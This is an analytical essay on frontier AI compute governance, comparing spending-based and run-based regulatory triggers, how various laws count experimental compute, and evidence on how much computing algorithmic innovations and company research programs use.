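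Christiano's reason for the pause also points to a weakness in the deterrence argument. Hendrycks and Khoja can be fairly confident that states will see each other's research because security at most laboratories is "remarkably lax". Christiano wants it tightened, since otherwise China could steal a superintelligence halfway through its development. Delaney notices the same conflict, and lists stopping short of the highest level of security among the policies that a supporter of MAIM might adopt. If the laboratories become secure, rival governments will still see the data centers, but they will know much less about the research inside them.

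## The view that the developer should be measured instead of the run

A company that finds a better method through thousands of small experiments still has to buy or rent chips and hire researchers, and its accounts record these costs however small each run was. Some scholars therefore want regulators to measure the developer's total effort instead of individual runs.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes that American law apply safety duties to a company because it is a large developer, whether or not any of its models crosses a compute threshold. Dean Ball is a policy analyst who later joined the White House's science office, and Ketan Ramakrishnan is a legal scholar.

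### A trigger based on yearly spending

Their sample statute covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. It counts spending on any activity intended to develop or train advanced models on large and diverse datasets, with the express or foreseeable aim that the models will handle a wide range of intellectual tasks. The $1 billion figure is an illustration, and legislators could choose another sum, count only spending on computing, or combine the spending trigger with a threshold for individual models.

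This definition covers small experiments without a special provision. A researcher who compares two training methods on a tiny model is doing work intended to develop an advanced model. The cost of that work counts even if the experiment fails, and nobody has to work out which finished model the experiment contributed to.

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a model-based rule can quickly go out of date. The California bill SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a computing cost of at least $100 million. That same month, OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, and a much smaller version, o1-mini, which beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the bill would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini.

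They also expect training compute to become harder to define. Developers often restart a failed run from a saved copy, and a rule would have to specify whether the repeated work counts twice. In their hardest case, a model above the threshold does most of the work of discovering a new architecture, and the developer uses that architecture to train a second model that stays below the threshold. Legislators would have to decide whether the second model should be treated like the first, and whether the answer changes if people did much of the work. A spending trigger avoids the question because it already covers the company.

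Some dangers don't come from any particular model. A developer might guard an important algorithmic secret so badly that a foreign government steals it and builds powerful models. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that regulators could require a large developer to report regularly on major new capabilities it has discovered. The developer might also have to disclose any major decision likely to bring a substantial gain in capability, including "some new form of training or algorithmic design". Regulators could then learn of a breakthrough from small experiments before anyone used it in a large run.

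Ball and Ramakrishnan base their approach on financial regulation. Regulators supervise banks as a whole because a bank's products change constantly and a failure in its procedures can quickly make a safe product dangerous. By contrast, regulators approve drugs individually because a drug maker's actions don't usually make a drug riskier after it ships. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are much more like banks. They add that the list of leading companies changes more slowly than the models do, and that legislators can follow it without much technical knowledge. By their count, only five to ten American firms were at the frontier in 2025. A high threshold could cover those firms and exempt startups.

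They take no position on how strict the duties should be. They list options ranging from public disclosure to the constant inspection that nuclear power plants face.

### Which computing counts

A government could instead limit a developer's total FLOP, which inspectors could check against its chips and power use. The government would then need a rule for which computing to count, and most existing rules leave out small experiments.

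In *Measuring Training Compute*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI companies, recommends counting training compute narrowly. It would exclude discarded versions and branches, reasoning that the final model does not explicitly include information from them. It would treat several networks as one model only if the developer trained them together at least partly end to end, meaning that the training adjusted them jointly.

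The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) state that providers should generally count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. If a provider generates 100 pieces of private training data and keeps the best ten, it must count the compute used for all 100. But the Commission does not require providers to count compute that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans". Its examples include exploratory research that leads to more efficient training techniques, the kind of research that worries critics of run-level inspection. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission says the list of exclusions may change.

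The Commission also excludes the training of reward models, which score another model's answers during reinforcement learning, and of parent models used in distillation, where a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs. Epoch AI's *Three Issues Undermining Compute-Based AI Policies* warns that both techniques can use a great deal of computing and improve capabilities but often go uncounted.

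Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) defend the exclusion of discarded branches in *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. They regard experiments as advancing the field, much as earlier published work does, rather than contributing directly to one model. They would count computing that updates the final model's parameters or produces training material tailored to its current state. For example, AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to generate each move and only about 10^11 to learn from it, so a count limited to parameter updates would miss more than 99% of the computing.

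Leaving experiments out makes sense for estimating what one model can do, because two identical models pose the same danger even if one developer ran 10,000 experiments to find the design and the other read about it in a paper. It makes much less sense for noticing that someone is searching for a better design.

Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes a way of counting computation that could include some experiments. He would count every computation whose result could have changed the model, then every computation that fed into those, stopping wherever a person had significantly changed the input. An experiment would count if software automatically used its results to choose a design, but probably not if researchers read the results and chose the design themselves.

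Both Aguirre and the Commission therefore base the distinction on human judgment. As AI systems take over learning from experiments, the Commission's exclusion should cover less, since it refers only to lessons that humans learn. The guidelines do not specify how much human involvement would keep an experiment out of the total.

### A developer with 10,000 small experiments

Suppose a developer does one training run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP and 10,000 experiments of 10^21 FLOP each. At half its peak speed, one H100 would complete such an experiment in about 23 days. The experiments add up to 10^25 FLOP, twice as much as the main run, which brings the project's total to 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Researchers use the results to choose the design of the main run and then discard the small models.

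| Counting rule | What counts | Total in FLOP | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | The final model's training | 5 × 10^24 | No |
| European Commission | The training and any private data generated for it | 5 × 10^24 | No |
| California's law | The original run and later modifications | 5 × 10^24 | No |
| *Keep the Future Human*, if researchers choose the design | The main run | 5 × 10^24 | No |
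| *Keep the Future Human*, if software chooses the design | The main run and the experiments | 1.5 × 10^25 | Yes |
| A count of the whole project | Every run, including discarded branches | 1.5 × 10^25 | Yes |

The European result depends on the purpose of the small jobs. If 6,000 of them had generated private training data for the main run, the developer would have to count another 6 × 10^24 FLOP. The total would then be 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold, although the project would have used the same chips for the same time.

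A whole-project count identifies the developer, but a spending trigger of $1 billion does not. Erben and colleagues estimate that 10^25 FLOP costs roughly $7 million, so this project's computing would cost about $10 million. Salaries and data would add to that, but would hardly bring the total near $1 billion.

A company that spent just under $1 billion in a year, and so stayed below the spending trigger, could perform nearly 5 × 10^26 FLOP at that price if a third of the money went to computing. That is almost fifty times the European threshold, and the company could divide it among any number of experiments. Adding a threshold for individual runs would cover the company's largest runs, but covering the smaller experiments would take a lower spending trigger or a limit on total research computing.

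### Revenue and spending in the law

Most duties in California's law, in force since 1 January 2026, apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Affiliates' revenue counts toward that threshold, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*.

However, the revenue test applies only to a company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. It reduces the number of companies with full duties and cannot extend those duties to a company that runs only small experiments, however rich it is. Revenue is also a poor measure of research. A laboratory financed by investors could spend billions while selling nothing, and a secret government project might have no revenue at all.

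The version of New York's RAISE Act signed in December 2025 covered frontier model developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Legislators then replaced this spending test with California's $500 million revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The amended law takes effect in January 2027, so the spending test will never apply.

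According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether and how to update the law's definitions of a frontier model and of the developers it covers. The legislature could use that review to consider research spending.

### Purpose, split companies and small groups

Total spending shows how much effort a company is making but not what the effort is for. Two companies might each spend $2 billion, one to make its chatbot cheaper to run and the other to automate its own research. Ball and Ramakrishnan can reply that the trigger only identifies which companies must make disclosures, which would then show what each is doing. Heim and Koessler similarly defend compute thresholds as a reason to look more closely.

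I find no fault with that reply inside a country whose government can demand records and punish false ones.

The reply fails between rival states, because a government can't compel a foreign laboratory to explain its budget. The government might not even learn the total, since a rival state can hide research spending inside a military or university budget.

Companies could also divide their spending among several firms so that none reached the trigger. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already deal with such arrangements. Bank regulators treat companies under common control as one, and bankruptcy courts can merge the affairs of related companies. So few firms are at the frontier that an attempt to split one up would be obvious. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) already adds affiliates' revenue together and defines an affiliate by direct or indirect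 control. The reply is fairly convincing for ordinary corporate groups, but less so for independent contractors that each do part of the research for a single customer.

A spending trigger has its own problems. Erben and colleagues warn that nobody has settled whether the cost of a model includes staff and experiments. Ball and Ramakrishnan's broad definition would include both, but accountants would still have to separate AI research from a large company's other work. Computing also gets cheaper by a factor of about 1.35 a year, according to the estimate Erben and colleagues use. If algorithmic efficiency also triples each year, a fixed budget buys about four times as much effective compute every year. A spending trigger can still identify the biggest developers in that case, but those below it will be able to build increasingly capable models.

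A small group with a new method is the hardest case for this view. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that dangerous capabilities may spread to developers well behind the frontier, and say they have no very good answer for how to regulate them. They argue that the largest developers would still pose distinctive risks, and that society should invest heavily in making critical infrastructure more resilient. Lowering the trigger enough to cover the developer in the example would also cover many startups, and leaving startups unregulated is one of the proposal's main attractions.

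European law partly addresses this by letting the Commission classify a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP as a systemic-risk model. But someone has to notice the model first, and the duties apply only to models on the Union market. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model that a company uses internally counts as on the market if that use is essential to a product or service the company provides to others, or if it affects people's rights in the Union. A group that used its model only for further research could meet neither condition.

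## How much computing it takes to find better algorithms

How far a small group could get depends partly on how much computing it takes to find better methods. The evidence on this seems to conflict. Many of the published improvements in pretraining took very little computing, often no more than a university department could afford. Yet the largest developers spend billions of dollars a year on research computing, only a small part of it on final training runs.

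### The cost of 36 published innovations

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, cataloged 36 pretraining improvements used in two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He picked these models because they were the best open ones when they came out and because their developers had described the training in detail. Both built on earlier models, so he also covered Llama 3's two predecessors and DeepSeek-V2. He left out methods that the developers had not used, even widely cited ones.

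He then went back to the paper behind each innovation and estimated its total FLOP by adding up the computing used to train every model in the paper. He also estimated the hardware capacity, meaning the number of operations per second all the researchers' chips could perform together. Because some papers gave too little detail, he could establish the hardware for only 23 of the 36.

"Attention Is All You Need," the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, reports training all its models on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips. Barnett estimates the total at 4 × 10^19 FLOP, including the ablation experiments. One H100 could repeat all of it in about a day and a half at 30% of its peak speed, roughly the share of peak speed DeepSeek achieved when it trained V3. At a rental price of $2 an hour, that would cost about $74.

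Other innovations cost much more, as these examples from Barnett's catalog show:

| Innovation | What it does | Year | Total FLOP | Hardware, in H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | Sets how training updates the parameters | 2017 | 1.8 × 10^19 | 0.3 |
| Transformer | Basic network design | 2017 | 4 × 10^19 | 0.08 |
| ZeRO | Divides the memory that training needs among many chips | 2019 | Negligible | 50 |
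| PTD-P | Combines three ways of dividing training among chips | 2021 | Negligible | 480 |
| FlashAttention | Speeds up a costly step in transformers | 2022 | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2.5 |
| Chinchilla scaling laws | Balance model size against amount of data | 2022 | 1.05 × 10^23 | Unknown |
| Multi-head latent attention | Saves memory when a model stores what it has read | 2024 | 1.56 × 10^23 | Unknown |
| Multi-token prediction | Trains a model to predict several fragments at once | 2024 | 3.85 × 10^23 | Unknown |

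Nine of the 36 used a negligible number of FLOP. Most of these are faster ways of doing the same mathematics with identical results, so researchers don't have to train a whole model to find out whether quality suffers. They run a few steps and measure the time and memory. But several of these methods spread a large model over many chips, so testing them takes many chips, even if only briefly. The PTD-P researchers needed the equivalent of about 480 H100s.

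Universities produced seven of the 36 methods, including AdamW and FlashAttention. Researchers did not need access to a frontier company's data centers to find a method that frontier models would use.

The computing needed to develop an innovation is rising, though. Leaving out the nine innovations with negligible FLOP, Barnett found that the number of operations used per innovation grew 2.53-fold a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.86 to 3.38. The capacity of the hardware used grew 2.14-fold a year (1.44 to 2.76). Chip performance per dollar improves only about 1.3-fold a year, so cheaper computing explains a small part of this growth. After allowing for it, the dollar cost of an innovation nearly doubled each year.

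The computing used by the largest training runs is growing even faster, by about fivefold a year. So although a typical published innovation takes more computing to develop each year, it takes a smaller fraction of what the largest run uses.

### What a cap would have stopped

Barnett next asked how many of the innovations researchers could have developed under two kinds of cap on computing. A FLOP cap limits the operations that a researcher or company may perform in a period, say 10^21 FLOP a month. Governments could enforce it by allocating time on central cloud computers or by having the chips count their own operations. A hardware cap limits the chips that an actor may own and use. A cap of 5,000 trillion operations per second, for example, would allow five H100s or 16 of Nvidia's older A100s. Governments could enforce it with a central register of chips and a way of checking their location.

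Even strict caps on computation and hardware would have ruled out only about half of the catalog. Of the 36 innovations, 21 used less computation than the roughly 2 × 10^21 FLOP it took to train GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Of the 23 whose hardware Barnett could establish, 13 used fewer than 8 H100 equivalents, and one used exactly 8. Caps at these two levels would together have allowed 13 of the 23.

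Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. He adds that U.S. chip export controls probably won't slow it in rival states either, because those states already have enough hardware for this kind of research.

His own table gives some reason to think that caps would restrict research more now than they would have in the past. The catalog runs from 2014 to 2024, and the early innovations took little compute partly because every model was small. All eight innovations from 2024 used more FLOP than GPT-2, and seven used more than 6 × 10^22. A cap at GPT-2's level would have ruled out all eight in the form in which researchers developed them.

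The hardware result is also weaker than it looks. Barnett lacks the hardware figure for ten of the twelve innovations that used more than 10^22 FLOP. At 30% utilization, 8 H100s would need about seven weeks to perform 10^22 FLOP and 16 months to perform 10^23. So a cap of 8 H100s would have made much of the recent work very slow.

Barnett's main reply is that researchers would adapt. They had plenty of chips and used them, and in his data, groups with more hardware performed more operations. Under a cap they would use smaller models, stop unpromising experiments earlier and run their machines for longer. They might also turn to ideas that need less computing to develop, which would be the most useful ideas to a developer with few chips.

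How much research a group can do under a monthly FLOP cap depends heavily on how long it has. If the limit were 10^21 FLOP a month, the median innovation in the catalog would take a little more than one month's allowance. Multi-token prediction, which used the most compute, would take 32 years' worth. Each group would also have its own allowance, and the 36 innovations came from many separate teams, so the cap would not have limited their combined computing.

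No law is that strict. The largest total in the catalog is about a twenty-sixth of the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and it is also below the 10^24 FLOP at which MIRI's draft treaty would ban a training run. Twelve of the totals fall between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the range the treaty would monitor, but some of these may not trigger monitoring because each total can cover many separate runs.

If the trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will use about 1,000 H100s and about 10^24 operations, not counting innovations that use a negligible number of operations. Those chips would take about five and a half weeks to perform that many operations. Barnett thinks that caps at these levels might slow progress in 2028. The caps would be 10 to 100 times lower than the hardware and operations that developers used for frontier models in 2025, so a government could in principle slow research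 without restricting most ordinary computing.

### What the catalog leaves out

Barnett counted the experiments reported in the paper that introduced each innovation. Finding the innovation took more computing than that, possibly much more, because papers rarely describe failed ideas or the trials that came before the published ones. He treats his totals as a lower bound on the computing that researchers used, but not on what they needed, since a more careful team might have managed with less.

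The totals also exclude the earlier work each paper built on and most of the later experiments that tested the method in larger models. Two methods appear in the catalog twice, which gives some idea of how much computing those later experiments take. Fill-in-the-middle training teaches a model to complete a gap in a text. The original paper's experiments used 6.55 × 10^22 FLOP, and DeepSeek's check of the method used 8.64 × 10^22. For multi-token prediction, DeepSeek used nearly half as much computing as the inventors had. In both cases, adopting someone else's method took less computing than a frontier training run, but still a considerable amount.

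Barnett's sample leaves out closed laboratories such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which work at the largest scale and keep many of their methods secret. If their best ideas required much larger experiments, his method could not detect it. The sample probably also overstates the Chinese share, because companies tend to cite their own work, and DeepSeek developed five of the 17 innovations that he traced to V3.

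The other gap is post-training, which Barnett deliberately left out. He wrote in July 2025 that it generally used much less computing than pretraining, so experiments on it might also need less, but he warned that this might not last. Epoch AI has pointed out that different training techniques give different amounts of capability for the same computing. The computing needed to find a better pretraining algorithm is therefore a poor guide to the computing needed to find a better one for reinforcement learning, where much of the recent progress has come from.

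Barnett also did not measure how much each innovation was worth. The transformer took among the least computing to develop of any innovation in the catalog, yet Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in 2024 that it was worth about two years of ordinary progress. Barnett suggests that future work should compare the computing each innovation took with the gain it produced.

### What companies spend on research computing

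The companies' accounts include the failures that published papers leave out. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, a newsletter from Epoch AI, compared what three developers spent on research computing with what their final training runs would have cost. Their formula for a run is:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

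DeepSeek-V3's training figures provide a check on the formula. Its pretraining took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP on chips with a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second. At 25% utilization and $2 per chip-hour, the formula gives 3.4 million chip-hours and $6.7 million. Both are about a fifth more than DeepSeek reported for training V3, so the method is accurate enough to distinguish a tenth of a budget from half of it.

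Denain and Wu took research spending for two of the companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, from the documents each published before listing in Hong Kong in January 2026. They matched this spending with models that came out about a quarter later, because developers pay for a model's research months before its release. They then repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different prices and utilization rates to see how much the result could change.

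The OpenAI figures are less direct because Epoch AI estimated them from press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown investors in September 2024, which included projections for the rest of the year. The documents listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research computing, but the $1 billion was one year's share of a cost spread over several years. Epoch assumed two years, which gives $2 billion for research computing in 2024 and $5 billion in total.

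They estimated that the final runs cost about $500 million. Most of that was for GPT-4.5, which they estimated was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, based partly on satellite images of a Microsoft data center in Arizona. Using about 63,000 chips for 122 days, near the middle of both ranges, would cost $370 million at $2 per chip per hour.

| Company | Period of spending | Research computing | Share for final runs | Everything else |
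|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $4.5 billion |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $109 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $189 million |

MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02. Denain and Wu could only estimate that it cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12%, but that figure is too low because they could not also exclude the research that went into Hailuo.

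"Everything else" includes small experiments, but also trial runs at larger scales, the generation of training data and whole models that the company never released. Some of these may have been large enough for an inspector of training runs to notice. The figures show that final runs are a minority of research spending, but not how much of the rest went to experiments too small to trigger an inspection.

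Shares of spending also differ from shares of FLOP, because chips that run experiments are idle more often than chips on final training runs, while researchers debug code, restart failed jobs or wait between runs. Suppose OpenAI's final runs achieved 30% utilization and its other work only 15%. The final runs would then account for about 17% of the operations instead of 9.6%. For them to account for half, the other work would have to use the chips about one-ninth as efficiently.

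At a declared site, low chip utilization in experiments would increase the number of chip-hours that inspectors cannot explain. If inspectors assume 50% utilization and the experiments reach 15%, they will be able to attribute only 30% of the chip-hours to the declared work.

Denain and Wu also looked for signs that catching up to the frontier costs less than advancing it. A company behind the frontier can read published papers, study rivals' models or train on their outputs, so it should need fewer experiments and devote more of its budget to final runs. MiniMax fits this pattern. Anthropic has accused it of drawing more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. Z.ai, which divides its budget much as OpenAI does, does not clearly fit. Denain and Wu draw no conclusion because their estimates cover only three companies and have wide margins of error.

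### Anthropic's newer figures

Anthropic made its prospectus for a stock market listing public in October 2026. Its computing and infrastructure cost $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Most of this went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers, according to Downing's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

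Anthropic spent more than about $4.5 billion on research computing in six months, as much as OpenAI spent outside final runs in all of 2024. At the equivalent of $2 per H100-hour, that would keep more than 500,000 H100s running continuously for those six months. Anthropic's total includes final training runs, so it can't be used to update the 9.6% figure.

Using press reports, Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025 and $2.7 billion on running its models for customers, so research took about 60% of its computing. It put the share at roughly 80% for MiniMax and 95% for Z.ai, which had far fewer customers to serve.

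Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026, according to Forlini (2026) in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* gives nearly $10 billion for the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

Anthropic has also begun to publish a finer breakdown of its computing use. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes compute allocation as one of three measures that would help the public follow AI development. The company estimated that in one week of July 2026, safety work took about 6% of its AI research computing and research driven by AI systems took about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). A company that can produce such figures evidently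 keeps records of what its chips are doing, including those that run small experiments.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that every company log all its chip-hours by type of work and disclose the totals. They argue that a company determined to mislead could defeat basic logging, but that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%. For a company with 500,000 chips, that would be 30,000 chips. An audit that accurate would reveal any large shift of computing into research but could easily miss a single project.

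### One experiment and a whole program

An experiment of 10^21 FLOP takes 8 H100s about five days at 30% utilization. The chips fit in one server and draw less than six kilowatts. At $2 per chip-hour, the $4.5 billion OpenAI spent on other research computing in 2024 would have paid for about 250,000 chips running for a year. That many H100s draw up to 175 megawatts before cooling. The price is uncertain, but at $3 per chip-hour the money would have paid for about 170,000 chips.

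The same assumptions put the published innovations and the companies' budgets on one scale:

| Work | Total FLOP | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| The transformer paper | 4 × 10^19 | 37 | $74 |
| One experiment of 10^21 FLOP | 10^21 | 930 | $1,900 |
| Multi-token prediction, the largest in the catalog | 3.85 × 10^23 | 360,000 | $710,000 |
| All 36 innovations | 1.5 × 10^24 | 1.4 million | $2.8 million |
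| All 36, with 99 unpublished FLOP for each published one | 1.5 × 10^26 | 140 million | $280 million |
| OpenAI's research computing in 2024, without final runs | About 2 × 10^27 | 2.25 billion | $4.5 billion |

All the experiments in Barnett's catalog together used about half as much computing as DeepSeek used to pretrain V3. OpenAI's research chips could have repeated them in less than six hours.

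Unreported failures probably explain part of this gap, but nobody knows how many there were. If there were 99 unpublished operations for each published one, as the fifth line of the table assumes, finding the 36 innovations would take about 16,000 H100s for a year. Those chips would cost about $500 million at the 2025 price, and a site that held them should be hard to overlook. Spread over ten years, about as long as the innovations took to appear, the work would need only 1,600 chips.

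A larger program mostly buys speed. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which ideas and the computing to test them are each of limited use without the other:

software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research computing^0.45

In the model, a project with as many researchers as OpenAI but only 2,500 chips, a hundredth of OpenAI's number, would progress at about an eighth of OpenAI's speed. It would need about eight years to match one year of OpenAI's work. The exponents are rough, and a real project could also use whatever other laboratories published or failed to protect. Still, a project small enough to hide would progress more slowly than a large one.

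Tadepalli concludes that the evidence favors rules that restrict research computing, while Barnett doubts that caps alone would slow progress much. These views are largely compatible. Barnett asked whether a team could have found a given idea under a cap, and for about half of the ideas it could. Greenblatt models how quickly a research program finds ideas one after another, and total computing matters for that speed, however small each experiment is.

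Outsiders can already estimate a developer's total computing. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world's working AI computing at the end of 2025. Since September 2026, it has published estimates for five leading developers, although these combine research with training and serving customers. Together, the five probably used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. An authority that watched only them would miss most of the chips that a smaller program could run on.

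Keeping up may also take more computing in the future. Suppose 27 innovations each took 10^24 FLOP, the median that Barnett projects for 2028, and unpublished work again used 99 times as much computing as published work. Finding them would then take about 285,000 H100s for a year. That is more than OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and too much to hide as a few small experiments. But the projection is based on how much computing researchers chose to use when they had plenty of chips, and a project with fewer chips might manage with less.

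DeepSeek is the closest case to a test of this, because American export controls limited the chips it could buy. Four of its five innovations in the catalog took between 8 × 10^22 and 2 × 10^23 FLOP, far more than the early innovations did. Yet each would have occupied the company's 2,048-chip cluster for less than four days. An outsider could have known about the cluster and still been unable to tell when it was being used for this work.

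## Whether results from small experiments hold at large scale

DeepSeek's cluster could test a new method in under four days, but the test shows only how the method performs at that size. A developer wants to know how it will perform in a run hundreds or thousands of times larger. If researchers can predict this from small runs, a hidden program may need only one large run, at the end of its research. Otherwise, it would need large runs throughout, and inspectors would have many chances to notice one.

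Researchers compare methods by compute-equivalent gain, which is the compute the old method needs to reach a given performance divided by the compute the new one needs. A gain of 2 means that the new method reaches the same performance with half the compute. Some methods give about the same gain in runs of every size. The gain from a scale-dependent innovation grows or shrinks with the size of the run, so a small experiment can understate or overstate the gain at large scale.

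### A method that looks useless in a small model

When a transformer writes text, it looks back at everything it has read before choosing each new fragment. To avoid repeating work, it stores two lists of numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier fragment. It looks back through several "attention heads" at once, and each head normally has its own keys and values. In 2019 Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, proposed multi-query attention, in which all the heads share one set. The size of the store without sharing is:

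bytes per fragment = 2 × layers × heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

A small model might have 6 layers and 8 heads per layer, with each head storing a key and a value of 64 numbers each for every token, at 2 bytes per number. That is about 12 kilobytes per token, or 12 megabytes for a text of 1,000 tokens, which any AI chip can hold. A model with 80 layers, 64 heads per layer and 128 numbers in each key and value stores 2.6 megabytes per token. For a text of 100,000 tokens that is 262 gigabytes, more than three H100s can hold. Sharing one set of keys and values among all the heads in a layer cuts this to about 4 gigabytes.

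*Rethinking LLM Advancement*, a paper from the University of Chicago, compares training with and without multi-query attention. In a model of about 50 million parameters, the gain was 0.67, where a gain below 1 means the method made training less efficient. In a model of about 110 million parameters, the gain was 0.93, still slightly worse than training without it. A test that looked only at training would miss any benefit the method has when the model is used.

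*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), a guest article for Epoch AI's newsletter by a member of the Chicago team, used multi-query attention as its main example of an innovation whose benefit appears only at scale. The example is weaker than it looks because the benefit comes when the model generates text, and the team's experiments measured training. Shazeer had measured both in 2019 on a small translation model. Training took about as long as before and the translations were about as good, but the time to generate each fragment of text fell from 46 microseconds to 3.8. The formula above gives the memory saving for a model of any size, so a large run is useful only for checking that sharing doesn't harm the quality of a large model's answers.

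### The Chicago experiments

The Chicago team sorted well-known innovations into those that depend on scale and those that don't, mostly by reading the papers that had introduced them. They then tested five on small copies of GPT-2:

| Method | Gain at about 50 million parameters | Gain at about 110 million |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention (looks back at only some of the text) | 0.52 | 0.96 |
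| Layer normalization (keeps the numbers inside the network in a steady range) | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding (marks the position of each fragment) | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalization, rotary encoding and FlashAttention together | 3.48 | 1.80 |

The team classed the first two methods as scale-dependent and the others as independent of scale. But the combined gain in the last row fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size, so by the team's numbers those methods also depend on scale, with gains that shrink rather than grow in the larger model. Two sizes are too few to show a trend. The team also trained every model for the same 50,000 steps, far short of completion, and the larger model may have been further from finishing.

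Josephson's larger claim is that scale-dependent innovations account for perhaps 99% of the total historical gain, with the transformer alone contributing a factor of 10 to 50. The claim rests on published literature, including the original transformer paper, in which a transformer trained with 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP did at least as well at translation as an older kind of network trained with 7.7 × 10^19. The transformer's gain was therefore already more than twentyfold in a run that one H100 could finish in two hours.

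### Two changes that account for most of the gain

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues ran more careful experiments to explain why Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, when tests on small models and published estimates together could account for a gain of less than 100-fold.

They started with a transformer of 3.6 million parameters and replaced one modern component at a time with an older one. They varied the activation function (the simple operation between layers), position encoding, normalization, optimizer (the rule for updating parameters) and schedule for how fast training proceeds. Rotary position encoding gave a gain of a factor of 1.44 and a newer activation function 1.17, while the choice of schedule made less than 5% difference. The gains also overlapped. The separate gains of four modern components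 multiply to 3.55, but replacing all four at once showed a combined gain of only 1.33.

They then compared transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one fragment after another. The transformers had between 1.6 and 29 million parameters, the LSTMs covered a similar range, and the final experiments took three days on eight Nvidia V100s, a chip from 2017. For each kind of network they fitted a curve to the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next fragment:

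loss = floor + A × C^(−a)

C is the compute in FLOP, and the floor is the error that no model could avoid. The exponent a, which sets how fast the loss falls with compute, was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Setting the two losses equal and solving for the LSTM's compute shows how the gain changes with C:

gain ∝ C^(0.093 ÷ 0.067 − 1) ≈ C^0.39

Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the transformer's advantage by about 2.4. By the same curves, the LSTM is the better choice below about 10^13 FLOP, which an H100 running at its peak performs in a hundredth of a second.

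The other scale-dependent change was a rule for dividing compute between a bigger model and more data. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most extra compute into a bigger model. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that model and data should grow at about the same rate. Gundlach and colleagues used the Chinchilla formula to calculate the gain from switching, without training any models for it. Their formula gives a gain of about 1.2 at 10^20 FLOP, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 and 9 at 2 × 10^23.

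In the November 2025 version of the paper, the two changes account for 91% of the total gain extrapolated to 2 × 10^23 FLOP. A revised version estimates a total gain of 3,360 times at 2023 levels of compute, with the two changes contributing a factor of 1,309. That is 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, which turns multiplied gains into sums. Innovations that help equally at every size contributed only a factor of 2.6.

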